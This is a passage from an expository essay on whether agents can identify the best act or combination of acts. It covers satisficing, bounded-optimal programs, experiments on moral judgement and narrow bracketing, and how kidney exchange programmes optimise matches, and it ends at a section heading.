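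In *Option Ranges*, the Open University philosopher Chappell (not the Richard Chappell who debated with Portmore) argues that "the best act" cannot serve even as a standard. Between any two similar options there is a third, so every agent has indefinitely many. Even a paralysed man who can move only one finger might spend a month tapping out a translation of the *Iliad* in Morse code. No finite being can know the results of surveying all these options, so none can ever know that an act was the best. Chappell concludes that a theory requiring the best act is empty.

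The number of options doesn't by itself show that no one can identify the best act. Suppose the value of a dose of x units is 9 − (x − 3)². There are infinitely many possible doses, but the best is 3, because a square is never negative, so no dose can be worth more than 9. Chappell considers a similar objection about finding the end of a line, and replies that no such proof is available for real options. That is usually true, but then the obstacle is that the agent doesn't know how value depends on the act.

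People can also show that an act was wrong by this standard, even when they can't identify the best act, because finding one better alternative is enough. This makes the standard useful for criticising and improving decisions, so the theory isn't empty.

Chappell has a better objection to the methods that consequentialists recommend in place of a full survey. If a method is supposed to be right because it has the best consequences, somebody has to compare it with every other method. If agents should look for the best option they can find in the time available, they have to optimise both the option they choose and the time they spend looking for it.

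### Only the options that come to mind

An agent would not need to compare a long list of acts if only the ones it thought of counted as options. Moore noted that in one legitimate sense, an act is impossible for someone who never thinks of it. A person's duty would then be the best of the acts she thinks of, and she might be able to identify it. But he held that when people speak of "duty", they also consider acts she could have done if she had thought of them.

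Moore was right to resist counting only the acts an agent has thought of. If only those counted, a charity director who thought of a single grant would do her duty by making it, however poor it was, and people could reduce their obligations by thinking less. It is more plausible to count the acts she could reasonably have thought of, but how long she ought to look for them is again a question about method.

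Whoever writes the list of options can also determine which act counts as best. Chappell recalls the shipwrecked sailor Dudley, who pressed his starving companions to kill one of the group so that the others could eat, when they wanted to wait for a ship. If Dudley had persuaded them to consider only killing one person or letting everybody die, killing would have been the best act on the list.

Some omissions are sensible, however. Bernard Williams described a man who, when a group is discussing what to do about business rivals, says that of course they could have the rivals killed, but should rule that out from the start. Williams thought a decent person wouldn't raise the idea. Leaving out such options saves time without changing the result, provided they are worse than something already on the list.

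### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that *satisfice*, which means that they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. Suppose an agent pays 2 to find and evaluate each option, and the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If its best option so far is worth a, the next one has a chance of (100 − a)/100 of being better, and would then be better by (100 − a)/2 on average. The expected gain from looking once more is therefore

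(100 − a)²/200.

At a = 80 this equals 2, the amount deducted for another look. The agent should therefore accept the first option worth at least 80, which it can do without knowing which option is best. On average it will look at five options and accept one worth 90, which leaves 80 after the deductions.

But the agent does have to know how the values are spread. If they were spread evenly up to 1,000, the right aspiration level would be about 937, and an agent that used it would average about 937 after costs. An agent that stopped at 80 would average about 538. If no option were worth more than 70, that second agent would search forever. Chappell similarly objects to Simon that a very good option is worth a very long search, and that we have no general way to tell whether such an option exists.

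Some philosophers treat satisficing as a standard of right action, on which any act that is good enough is right. If "good enough" means close to the best, the agent must know at least an upper limit on the best act's value. In the earlier budget example, no purchase could be worth more than 106, so a purchase worth 100 fell short of the best by at most 6. If "good enough" means reaching a fixed level, the agent can tell whether an act is right by evaluating that act alone. But if that level is 80 or lower, an agent that has already found two equally easy options, worth 80 and 95, may choose the one worth 80, which an optimising agent has no reason to do.

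### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose optimising programs instead of acts. They argue that no real agent can always choose the act with the highest expected value, because calculating takes time. A chess program that eventually finds the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Working out how best to spend thinking time on each decision also takes time, and can be harder than the original problem.

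A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program l that achieves the highest value of

V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments it may face, with their probabilities, and V is the average value that the program actually achieves, including any losses from delay. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs. That number is enormous but finite, so at least one of those programs would do best at tournament chess. Unlike perfect rationality, this is a standard that some program can meet.

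Their example of such an agent is a letter-sorting machine that must direct each letter to a bin before the next arrives. In a simplified version, the machine can use three decision rules. One takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, another takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The 7-second rule finishes in time 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on its own. The 5-second rule finishes in time half the time and is worth 0.25. No sequence of the three rules is worth more than 0.25, and the 7-second rule, which makes the best decisions, contributes nothing to any sequence that reaches that value.

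Russell and Subramanian also describe a way to handle an unknown deadline. The machine runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight. Whenever the deadline arrives, the last program to finish was designed for more than a quarter of the time that has passed. A machine four times as fast will therefore do at least as well as the original machine would have done if the deadline had been known in advance.

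The designer still has to find these programs, so the problem of identifying the best option passes from the agent to the designer, who has even more options to choose from. Russell and Subramanian prove results for simple sequences of rules, but expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve when the designer can choose from a wider range of programs. They say they are not yet ready to announce the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer.

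The move still has practical advantages. A designer can search once, before any letters arrive, and use the result for millions of them. She can also run two programs on the same thousand letters and keep the better one, without proving that it is the best. This partly answers Chappell, because an agent can have good evidence that one method is better than another without surveying all methods. The move helps much less with a decision unlike any the agent has faced before.

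Even the best program does not always choose the best act. The 5-second rule will sometimes misdirect a letter that the 7-second rule would have sorted correctly in time. Someone who accepts Bales's distinction can say that the machine was well designed but did the wrong thing in that case. If the machine's act instead counts as right because the best program produced it, morality no longer requires the best act.

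### Comparing an act only with not doing it

Gustafsson's binary view would shorten the comparison more, because it judges an act only against its omission. To judge whether Dr. Jill ought to give drug B, one needs only the values of giving it and of not giving it, instead of a value for each of 24,000 drugs and all their combinations.

But one of the two is the value of what would happen if she didn't give B, and that depends on what she would do instead. Suppose A is in fact the cure. Giving B leads to 75. If she would otherwise give nothing, which leads to −50, she ought to give B. If she would otherwise give A, which leads to 100, giving B is wrong. She therefore has to predict her own behaviour as well as the effects of the drugs, including the distant effects that worried Lenman.

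Hájek doubts that there is always a fact to predict. Someone who helped an old lady across the street could have gone to the pub instead. There is no truth about the exact millisecond at which he would have arrived, yet that millisecond could affect who is later born. "Not giving B" is no more specific than "going to the pub". Dr. Jill could use probabilities for what she would otherwise do and what would follow, but she would have to estimate them.

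The saving also applies only to the verdict on B. If another drug, D, would cure the patient completely and she isn't going to give it, the binary view implies that she ought to give D, whether or not she has heard of it. To find all her obligations, she would have to test every drug and every combination. On this view, an agent avoids all wrongdoing only by performing a best combination of acts, so she can't know she has done nothing wrong unless she knows that no other combination would have been better.

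## Experiments on people and machines that choose combinations

People rarely know all their options, and they can choose badly even with only four combinations to compare. Using small sets of acts, some psychologists and economists have studied how people value several acts together, and others have studied whether people find the best combination when shown the values.

### Adding or averaging misdeeds

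In the 1960s the psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people judge a combination of deeds by judging each one separately and then averaging the results. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, tested this on undergraduates in Los Angeles. First, 81 students rated 16 single misdeeds on a nine-point scale, which Birnbaum reversed so that lower numbers mean worse deeds. Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 8.79, pocketing a waitress's tip 4.85, and poisoning a neighbour's dog, whose barking was a nuisance, 1.95. Another 100 students then rated 25 pairs of misdeeds, and 38 more rated 64 pairs twice each.

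If people rate a pair of deeds by adding their values, or by averaging them with fixed weights, replacing one deed with a worse one should lower the rating by the same amount whatever the other deed is. Both rules failed this test. The second deed made a large difference when the first was mild and a much smaller one when the first was terrible. In the first experiment, 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern.

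The scale could have caused this pattern, since a pair that includes poisoning a dog is rated near the bottom and can't go much lower. Birnbaum checked this by removing every pair that contained either of the two worst deeds. In the second experiment he also changed the labels to leave more room at the bad end. The pattern remained both times.

The simple rules still predicted the average ratings well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. Birnbaum points out that this is weak evidence for them, because any rule that rates pairs as worse when their deeds are worse would score highly. The rules erred systematically when the two deeds differed greatly. Students rated such pairs lower than the average, closer to the worse deed. For example, the average for poisoning the dog and keeping the dime is 5.37, about the same as for giving money to a cause one doesn't believe in to escape criticism (5.33).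 A rule that took account of the gap between the deeds reduced the squared errors by more than half.

Birnbaum could not settle why this happens. People may give worse deeds more weight, perhaps because such deeds call for punishment. Or they may have a more definite idea of how bad a terrible deed is, which anchors their judgement of the pair.

### Whether good deeds can make up for a terrible one

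Those pairs contained only misdeeds. Johnson and Ahn's *Principles of moral accounting* cites Birnbaum's later work (1973) for the finding that someone who has done something extremely bad needs many good deeds to repair the bad impression, if it can be repaired at all. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) likewise report that people rate someone who has done a very bad deed as immoral even if that person has also done several very moral ones.

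A plain average can't produce this result. Suppose a terrible deed is worth 2 and each good deed is worth 9. The average is 5.5 after one good deed and 8 after six, and it approaches 9 as more are added. If people's ratings stay low, the terrible deed must carry extra weight.

More recent research disagrees about the weights. Justin Landy and Alexander Perry summarise five of their own studies in the Cognitive Science Society's *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?* and conclude that people form an unweighted average of everything relevant they know about a person. But their participants judged people by how often they showed traits such as honesty and compassion. Someone can be short on compassion without having done anything as memorable as poisoning a dog, so a single terrible fact may have had little chance to dominate the judgments in these studies. Landy and Adriazola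 (2026) reviewed the field in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments* and proposed an average that gives negative information more weight, which is closer to Birnbaum's findings. They say the research behind this proposal is limited.

The rule may also vary from person to person. In *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, Forsyth (1985) sorted people by how far they accept universal moral rules and how idealistic they are. He asked them to judge someone who produced a good or bad result by keeping or breaking a moral norm. An average with unequal weights fitted the judgements of the more idealistic participants, whether or not they accepted universal rules. These idealistic participants gave little credit for keeping the norm when the result was extremely bad.

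Other researchers think people may use deeds as evidence to update the probability that someone has a certain character, rather than averaging at all. Suppose half of all people are vicious, and vicious people are twice as likely as others to do a certain thing. Seeing someone do it once raises the probability that he is vicious from 1/2 to 2/3. A second, independent act raises it to 4/5, whereas averaging two equally telling acts would give the same result as one. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2022), in *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions*, compared models of both types in two experiments, the first with 187 participants. Judgements of virtue and of vice followed different rules, and whether updating or averaging fitted better depended on how the information was structured.

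The exact rule is still in dispute, but plain addition fits the evidence on moral judgement poorly. A person who wants to do the most good would often need to use plain addition.

### How a small good deed can lower the average

Suppose a set of n deeds has an average value of m. Adding a deed worth x changes the average by

(x − m)/(n + 1).

Adding an act of value x to a set with average value m lowers the average whenever x is less than m, even if x is positive. If rescuing a child is worth 9 and returning a lost glove is worth 3, the two add up to 12 but average 6. An agent that chose the set with the highest average would rescue the child but not return the glove, needlessly losing 3 in value.

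Anderson's model also allows for an initial impression, formed before anything is known about the person. Suppose that impression is neutral, worth 0, and counts as much as one deed. The rescue alone then gives (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5, and a second rescue raises this to (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6, so a person's average can rise when they do more good. The rescue and the glove together give (0 + 9 + 3)/3 = 4, which is still lower than the rescue alone.

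The same averaging also raises a wrongdoer's score when he adds a milder wrong. On Birnbaum's scale, a man who poisons a dog scores 1.95, but a plain average gives him 5.37 if he also keeps a dime that isn't his. Giving the worse deed more weight reduces this improvement but doesn't remove it unless keeping the dime has no weight.

*The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes a similar effect in shopping. People who rated an excellent bed alone gave it higher ratings than other people gave the same bed together with a moderately good chest. Rhesus monkeys also preferred a favourite food by itself to the same food with something they liked less. Each shopper saw only one offer, so none knowingly turned down the chest, and the effect may depend partly on judging one set at a time.

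The nearest recent evidence on moral judgement concerns morally irrelevant details. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 participants in total. People judged a good or bad person less extremely when the description included irrelevant information, and the effect was more robust for bad people. This would be expected if people averaged in the neutral details, but the researchers prefer the explanation that extra details make the person less like a typical villain or saint. The studies tested neutral facts rather than small good deeds, so they don't directly show that returning the glove would make the rescuer look worse.

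### Blame and the value of the result

Johnson and Ahn tested how people balance good acts against bad ones, and found a pattern that neither adding nor averaging outcomes explains. They illustrate it with four people. Betty drops litter. Anna drops litter and then picks up the same amount. Christine drops litter and then picks up twice as much. Diane picks up litter first and then drops the same amount.

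If we count only litter, Betty leaves the world worse, Anna and Diane leave it as it was, and Christine improves it. Across nine studies, Johnson and Ahn found that a good act like Anna's reduces blame but doesn't remove it. Doing twice as much good, as Christine does, reduces blame only slightly more. A good act also earns more credit when it comes after the harm than before it, so people judge Anna more favorably than Diane although the result is the same. Good acts also count for more when they are similar to the harm, so picking up litter offsets littering more than an unrelated kindness does.

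Participants' inferences about a person's character explained much of this. Someone who cleans up afterwards seems sorry, while someone who cleans up first may seem to be trying to justify the mess in advance. Such inferences are reasonable when deciding whom to trust, but they don't measure how good the outcome was.

Johnson and Ahn calculate that a return flight between New York and Los Angeles emits 1.3 tons of carbon dioxide per passenger, and that seven trees, planted for about $13, would absorb it. If the trees do absorb it, flying and planting together leave the climate no worse off than staying at home. Critics still compare such payments to buying a clean conscience. An agent that used public praise or blame as its value function would therefore optimise its reputation, and could rank combinations differently than it would by the good they do.

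### Two gambles on one page

The studies of judgement leave room for argument about which answers are mistakes. A short questionnaire by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman leaves much less. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both:

- Choose between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
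- Choose between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

In the first decision 84% chose A, and in the second 87% chose D. The pair A and D was the most popular combination, with 73% of participants, and only 3% chose B and C. Adding the payoffs gives these totals:

| Pair | Possible totals | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Lose $510 for certain | −$510 |
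| A and D | 25% chance to gain $240, 75% chance to lose $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25% chance to gain $250, 75% chance to lose $750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 1/16 chance to gain $1,000, 6/16 chance of nothing, 9/16 chance to lose $1,000 | −$500 |

Together, B and C give the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in each case. Anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer B and C, however cautious they are. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 86 people the two pairs already combined, all 86 chose the combination of B and C.

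B and C are the better pair because, for any target total, they give at least as good a chance of reaching it. Before the draws, nobody who cares only about the total has a reason to choose A and D. But B and C won't always pay more, because the gambles are separate. Someone with A and D might be lucky with D and finish $240 ahead, when B would have failed and left someone with B and C $750 behind.

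The mistake comes from how people feel about risk, not from an interaction between the payoffs, which simply add up. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people compare outcomes with where they stand now, and each extra dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. In a simplified version that uses square roots, a gain of $240 feels like √240 ≈ 15.5 and a 25% chance of $1,000 feels like 0.25 × √1,000 ≈ 7.9, so the person chooses A. A sure loss of $750 feels like −27.4 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 feels like −23.7, so the person chooses D. The person gives up $10 on average to avoid risk in the first decision, then takes on risk in the second without improving the average outcome.

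Someone who ranked gambles by their average payoff could make each choice separately without this danger. She would choose B and be indifferent between C and D.

### Real money and a general result

The $1,000 gambles were imaginary. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a smaller version with real payments, in which 60% chose A and D. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory with a sure gain of £2.40, a sure loss of £7.50 and gambles over £10. They told participants that both choices would count towards their payment and that the draws were independent. In this version, choosing A and D instead of B and C cost a participant ten pence.

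With these real payments, 28% chose A and D. With the same small sums but no payment, 34% did. When the sums were imaginary and a hundred times larger, about 60% did. The mistake was less common than in 1981, but payment didn't eliminate it. The comparison doesn't show whether people would make the mistake as often with large sums that were real.

Showing the combinations had a much larger effect. When participants could choose directly among the four pairs, nobody in the laboratory chose A and D. In a representative survey of Americans, the share choosing that pair fell from 66% to 6%. Rabin and Weizsäcker tried the same change on two other problems in the survey. In one, the share of people making such a choice fell from 40% to 3%. In the other it fell only from 50% to 29%, and they say they don't understand why so many people still chose the worse pair.

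They call the habit of choosing each part without regard to the rest *narrow bracketing*, and they used a statistical model of their data to estimate its share at about 89%. That estimate assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk, which they admit is a strong assumption. The 28% is a more direct measurement, but it misses people who choose narrowly and happen to avoid a bad pair. Education made no significant difference to how often people in the survey chose a worse combination.

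Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that the danger extends beyond the feelings about gains and losses that Tversky and Kahneman described. It applies to any agent who chooses narrowly and would give up a different amount to avoid a risk if all the possible payoffs rose by a fixed sum. For some pair of independent choices, such an agent takes a combination that is worse in the same sense as A and D.

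Suppose she values an even chance of £0 or £100 at £40, and an even chance of £100 or £200 at £148. She would give up £10 of the average payoff to avoid the risk in the first gamble, but only £2 to avoid it in the second.

1. Offer her £41 or the gamble between £0 and £100. She takes the £41.
2. Offer her £147 or the gamble between £100 and £200. She takes the gamble.
3. Her total is £141 or £241, with equal chances.
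4. If she had made the opposite choices, it would have been £147 or £247, with equal chances.

She has given up £6 for nothing, although each choice matched her preferences. The proof shows that this can happen even to an agent that mostly considers the total and gives only a little weight to each gamble by itself. Rabin and Weizsäcker acknowledge that it doesn't show how often such pairs arise in ordinary life. Still, if someone makes hundreds of separate choices, one such pair is enough to make the whole set worse than another she could have had.

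### Searching for the best selection

Showing people the whole list solves the problem easily when there are four combinations, but it becomes impractical as the number of acts grows, and people then have to search. In 2016 Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts studied how people search using the knapsack problem, with weights and a weight limit in place of costs and a budget. The participants could see the value of every item, so any failure had to come from the search.

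Murawski and Bossaerts needed a measure of difficulty for single cases, because one can infer little about any particular case from NP-hardness. They based it on an algorithm by the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni, which starts with a few chosen items and then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of value to weight among those that still fit. The difficulty of a case is the smallest number of items that someone has to choose correctly at the start for this procedure to produce the best selection.

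The earlier example with a budget of 10 has a difficulty of 1. Simple filling starts with A, which leaves no room for B or C, and stops at a total of 66. But if the agent puts B in first, A no longer fits, so simple filling adds C and the total is 100. When the difficulty is 3, the agent has to get three acts right before simple filling is useful.

People did worse on harder cases, much as a computer program would. Only a minority found the best selection. Those who did often found it quickly, but seemed not to realise it was the best. Participants also kept working well past the point where more effort was likely to improve their selection.

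Juan Pablo Franco worked with Murawski, Bossaerts and others on measures of difficulty that don't refer to any one algorithm. They used yes-or-no versions of such problems, for instance whether some selection reaches a target value within the weight limit. If the target is very low, almost any sensible selection reaches it, and if it is very high, a person can soon see that none will. The hard cases lie between these extremes, where a random problem is about as likely to have a solution as not. In 2022 they reported that such measures predicted both how long people took and how often they were right. This held for the knapsack problem, a version of the travelling salesman problem and a logical puzzle about whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

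Computational complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, but measures based on it also predict where people fail on problems small enough to fit on a screen.

### Programs that learn values by acting

In all these tasks the experimenter supplied the payoffs, but the programs in Stenseke and Balkenius's simulation had to discover them by acting. Two of the programs tried every act before settling on the best. A third repeated any act it had found to have a positive value, without checking whether another would be better.

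Stenseke and Balkenius counted the steps each program took to reach a decision. The third program was much faster than the one that compared all its recorded values every time, but it settled on acts that were good enough and often not the best. If values are spread evenly between −40 and 40, the first positive act a program finds is worth about 20 on average, while the best of ten acts is worth about 33. The third program would then give up roughly 13 in value at every later decision to save time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how one weighs value against time, which the simulation measures separately.

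The step counts leave out the harm done during the search. On the same assumption, about half of the acts do harm, and the worst of ten is worth about −33. A program that tries everything performs each of these harmful acts once. This would be a dangerous way to learn which two drugs are lethal together. Stenseke and Balkenius say that the strategy suits situations in which no act has a devastating consequence.

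These programs choose single acts, so the experiment says nothing directly about combinations.

The third program also illustrates a common gap in tests of machines. All three programs would eventually pass a test that checked only whether the chosen act did more good than harm. To tell them apart, the tester has to compare each program's choice with the best available value. The same is true of planning programs and language models. In the earlier task of turning on 20 lights, a plan with 22 flips that switches one light off and on again still works, and the tester can tell that it isn't the best only by comparing it with the known minimum of 20. Even a high score for producing workable plans is therefore no evidence that a system optimises.

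### When the values are in dispute

Tversky and Kahneman could call choosing A and D a mistake by assuming only that people prefer more money. In the knapsack experiment, participants could read each item's value on the screen. But people choosing between moral acts often disagree about the values, so a surprising choice may reflect different values rather than a mistake.

The relief agency in the earlier example could get 17 by repairing the road and sending both medicine and food, but only 5 by sending the supplies alone. Suppose a participant in an experiment leaves out the repair. She may have overlooked how much more the trucks can carry, or she may think it wrong to send workers onto an unstable slope so that others can get supplies sooner. The table doesn't include that harm, so an experimenter who marks her answer against it will count an error in both cases.

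Researchers can avoid this problem by testing whether people's answers agree with one another. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain result. A second group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but only 22% preferred the certain one. If the two groups were alike, changing the wording would change the answers of at least half the people in either group.

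Tversky and Kahneman showed that many people's answers depend on something those people would probably call irrelevant. They could identify this problem without deciding how many lives justify a gamble. Their result gives no reason to prefer the certain programme or the gamble, and a person who always chose the gamble would pass the test even if she was wrong to choose it.

Birnbaum's results require even more care to interpret. He asked students to judge by their own values, and their ratings were not additive. That would be a mistake only if the wrongness of two deeds together is the sum of the wrongness of each, which philosophers such as Kagan deny. The ratings are good evidence of how the students judged, but not that their judgements were correct.

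An experiment could still use a participant's own values as the standard. She would make several moral choices separately, then see the combinations side by side and rank them, much as Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants did with money. If she prefers a combination she could have had to the one she chose, she has reason to revise something. She might decide that her separate choices were careless, or that the list of totals left out what she cared about when she made them, but the experimenter can't decide for her which explanation is right.

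## Kidney exchange as a working case

Kidney exchange programmes choose among combinations of acts several times a year. They have to settle on values first, because a computer can't rank the combinations without a definite objective. According to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025), around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help. In 1986 Felix Rapaport suggested that two incompatible donor-patient pairs could swap donors. Surgeons in South Korea carried out the first exchanges in 1991, and the Netherlands set up the first national programme in 2004.

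### Cycles and chains

In a *cycle* of three pairs, donor A gives to patient B, donor B gives to patient C, and donor C gives to patient A. A *chain* starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The recipient's own willing donor then gives to the next patient. In the United Kingdom, the last donor in a chain gives to someone on the national waiting list.

Suppose donor A gives a kidney and donor C, whose kidney was meant for patient A, then withdraws. Patient A has no transplant, and her donor cannot donate again. To prevent this, programmes try to carry out all the donor operations in a cycle simultaneously, which is difficult for long cycles. Chains are safer because each patient can receive a kidney before their own donor gives one. British cycles and chains contain at most three transplants, according to *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme* by NHS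 Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme. The University of Glasgow's *Algorithms for paired kidney donation* dates three-way exchanges to 2008, short chains to 2012 and long chains to 2015.

Each transplant is an elementary act, and an *exchange* is one cycle or chain of them. The complex act S is a set of exchanges in which no donor or patient appears twice.

### The British objective

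The scheme runs its matching program every January, April, July and October. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026, lists five criteria in order of priority:

1. Include as many effective two-transplant exchanges as possible. A three-transplant exchange counts as one if it has a two-transplant exchange embedded in it.
2. Include as many transplants as possible.
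3. Include as few three-transplant exchanges as possible.
4. Have as many embedded two-transplant exchanges as possible within the three-transplant ones.
5. Achieve the highest total match score.

Each criterion decides only between selections that tie on all the earlier ones. The match score gives a transplant 50 points for every previous run in which the patient took part, and up to 50 more if the patient is *sensitised*, meaning they have antibodies that would attack many donors' kidneys. A close tissue match earns up to 15 points, and a gap of less than 20 years between the donors' ages earns 3. Sensitisation, tissue match and age gap together add at most 68 points, so a patient who has taken part in two more runs than another always scores higher.

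The order of the criteria can change which selection is best. Suppose pairs A, B and C can form a three-way cycle with no smaller exchange inside it, and A can also swap with D, but A can take part in only one of these exchanges. Under the British rules, the swap is selected because it scores one point on the first criterion and the cycle scores none. Spain's programme maximises the number of transplants first, so it would choose the cycle.

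NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) records 874 adult living-donor kidney transplants in the year to March 2025, including 164 from paired or pooled donation. Over the last four years covered by the report, the scheme's matching runs led to 810 transplants, almost two-thirds of them in chains. NHSBT's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) gives newer totals only for all organs combined, with 953 living-donor transplants in the year to March 2026, down from 994.

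NHSBT (2020) reports the results of a single run in February 2020. From 299 pairs and 29 altruistic donors, the program selected 4 two-way cycles, 8 three-way cycles, 6 short chains and 17 long chains, which would have produced 95 transplants.

### Why a limit of three makes the problem hard

If a programme allows only swaps between two pairs, fast methods can find the largest possible set of swaps. The problem is also easy if cycles can have any length. The programme then assigns every patient exactly one donor, and pairs that stay out keep their own donors. Each pair in the exchange gives one kidney and receives one, so following the kidneys from any pair eventually leads back to it. Any such assignment therefore consists of cycles, and computers can find the best assignment quickly.

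Without a limit on cycle length, the best assignment may contain a cycle of forty pairs, which no group of hospitals could carry out. With a limit of three pairs per cycle, the program has to choose small groups that don't share any members. Deciding whether a collection of possible threesomes contains a selection that includes everyone exactly once is NP-complete. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) proved that maximising the number of transplants is NP-hard for any fixed limit of three or more, even without altruistic donors.

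Fast approximate methods exist, but for cycles of up to three pairs, Barkel and colleagues report a guarantee of only about two-thirds of the maximum number of transplants. In a bad case, a programme using such a method could miss about a third of the possible transplants.

### Finding the best selection and proving it

Most exact methods use *integer programming*, which describes a choice by whole-number variables and linear constraints. For each possible exchange c, let x_c be 1 if the programme selects it and 0 if it doesn't, and let n_c be the number of transplants in it. To maximise transplants, the program solves:

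maximise the sum of n_c × x_c over all exchanges c,

subject to: for each pair or altruistic donor, the x_c of the exchanges that include them add up to at most 1.

The solver then uses branch and bound, as in the earlier budget example. When it allows fractions to find an upper limit, it also gets a number for each pair. In the example with the cycle A–B–C and the swap A–D, these numbers can be 2 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. No exchange contains more transplants than the sum of its members' numbers. Selected exchanges can't share members, so no selection can contain more transplants than the sum of all four numbers, which is 3. The cycle contains 3 transplants, so it is optimal.

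In a pool the size of the British one, the list of exchanges is manageable. Even if every donor suited every patient, 299 pairs could form only about 8.8 million three-way cycles. With 10,000 pairs there could be more than 300 billion, too many to list.

Abraham and colleagues solved this with *column generation*, which adds exchanges to the list only when they could improve the result. Suppose the list starts with only the swap between A and D. A price of 2 for A and 0 for everyone else proves that 2 is the limit for that list. The program then searches for an exchange with more transplants than the total price of its members. It finds the cycle A–B–C, which has three transplants and a total price of 2, adds it to the list and recalculates the prices. When no such exchange remains, the prices give a valid limit for all possible exchanges, including those the program never listed. With this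 method, they found selections and proved them optimal for simulated pools of 10,000 pairs, with cycles of at most three pairs.

National programmes usually have several objectives. The solver can find the best value for the first, add a constraint that preserves that value, and move on to the next, so it may have to solve several NP-hard problems in a row. Maxence Delorme and colleagues reduced the running time in 2024, partly by discarding exchanges that can't appear in any optimal selection and by switching formulations between objectives. They showed that this worked for the British, Spanish and Dutch objectives.

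Barkel and colleagues used more than ten years of processing time to compare the running times of 49 methods on 4,320 artificial pools that resemble British data. Theorists are still improving the worst-case guarantees. *Kidney Exchange* (2025) presents faster *parameterised* algorithms, whose running time grows very rapidly only with some chosen feature of the problem, and tighter limits on how fast such algorithms can be.

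Those guarantees are far from what happens in practice. One exact algorithm from 2018 takes on the order of 2ⁿ × n³ steps for n pairs, or more than 10⁹⁷ steps for 299 pairs. Integer programming also lacks a practical guarantee for every possible pool, but real pools have enough structure that programmes can use it routinely.

### When one failure stops a whole cycle

After a matching run, laboratories check that each selected donor and patient really are compatible. Some are not, and some people fall ill or withdraw. Suppose each transplant can go ahead with probability p, independently of the others, and a cycle goes ahead only if all of its transplants can. The expected number of transplants is then

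2 × p² for a cycle of two pairs, and 3 × p³ for a cycle of three.

The longer cycle is better when 3p³ > 2p², which simplifies to p > 2/3.

The value of a set of transplants depends on how they are linked, so it is not additive. Three independent transplants, each with probability p of going ahead, are worth 3p, which is 2.4 when p is 0.8. In a cycle, none can go ahead unless all three do, so they are worth 3p³, or 1.536. A chain of three that stops at the first failure but keeps the transplants already done is worth p + p² + p³, or 1.952.

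The expected value of a set of exchanges is the sum of the expected values of each exchange, as long as the programme never rematches people left over from one that fails. It can therefore plan for failure by replacing n_c in its formula with the expected number of transplants in exchange c, though the probabilities needed to calculate that number are hard to estimate.

In the four years to March 2025, 71% of the transplants that the British scheme identified went ahead. Its ambition for 2010–2020, according to Burnapp, Lumsdaine and Shorrock, was for 75% of matched donors to donate. One problem can stop two or three transplants, so p is higher than 71%. If every exchange had been a two-way cycle, p² would be 0.71 and p about 0.84, and if every exchange had been a three-way cycle, p would be about 0.89. Both are well above 2/3. The calculation is rough because most British transplants come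 from chains and failures aren't always independent, but it suggests that the average three-way cycle is worth the risk.

On these estimates, the swap between A and D is worth 1.4 to 1.6 expected transplants and the cycle A–B–C is worth 1.8 to 2.1, yet the first British criterion favours the swap. A defender of the rules could answer that the formula omits two drawbacks of three-way cycles: they take longer to arrange, and a failure delays three patients instead of two. Even so, the rules may give up some transplants in cases like this one.

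The criterion looks much better when the three-way cycle has a two-way exchange embedded in it. Suppose donor B also suits patient A, so that A and B can swap if C drops out. The full cycle goes ahead with probability p³. The swap needs two transplants to be possible, and the programme uses it only when at least one of the two transplants involving C is not. The total is

3p³ + 2p²(1 − p²),

which is always more than the 2p² from planning the swap alone (unless p is 0). At p = 0.8 it is about 2.0 instead of 1.28. Both the United Kingdom and Spain use fallbacks of this kind, and Barkel and colleagues report that they have increased the number of transplants that go ahead in practice.

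Other ways of planning for failure have mixed effects. John Dickerson and colleagues developed a method that maximises the expected number of transplants, but it can pass over highly sensitised patients, whose transplants are more likely to fail. Those patients did better when the researchers planned over several rounds. In the British scheme, doctors try to prevent failures by reviewing possible matches with medically complex donors and ruling out unsuitable ones before the matching program runs.

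### Ties and who benefits from them

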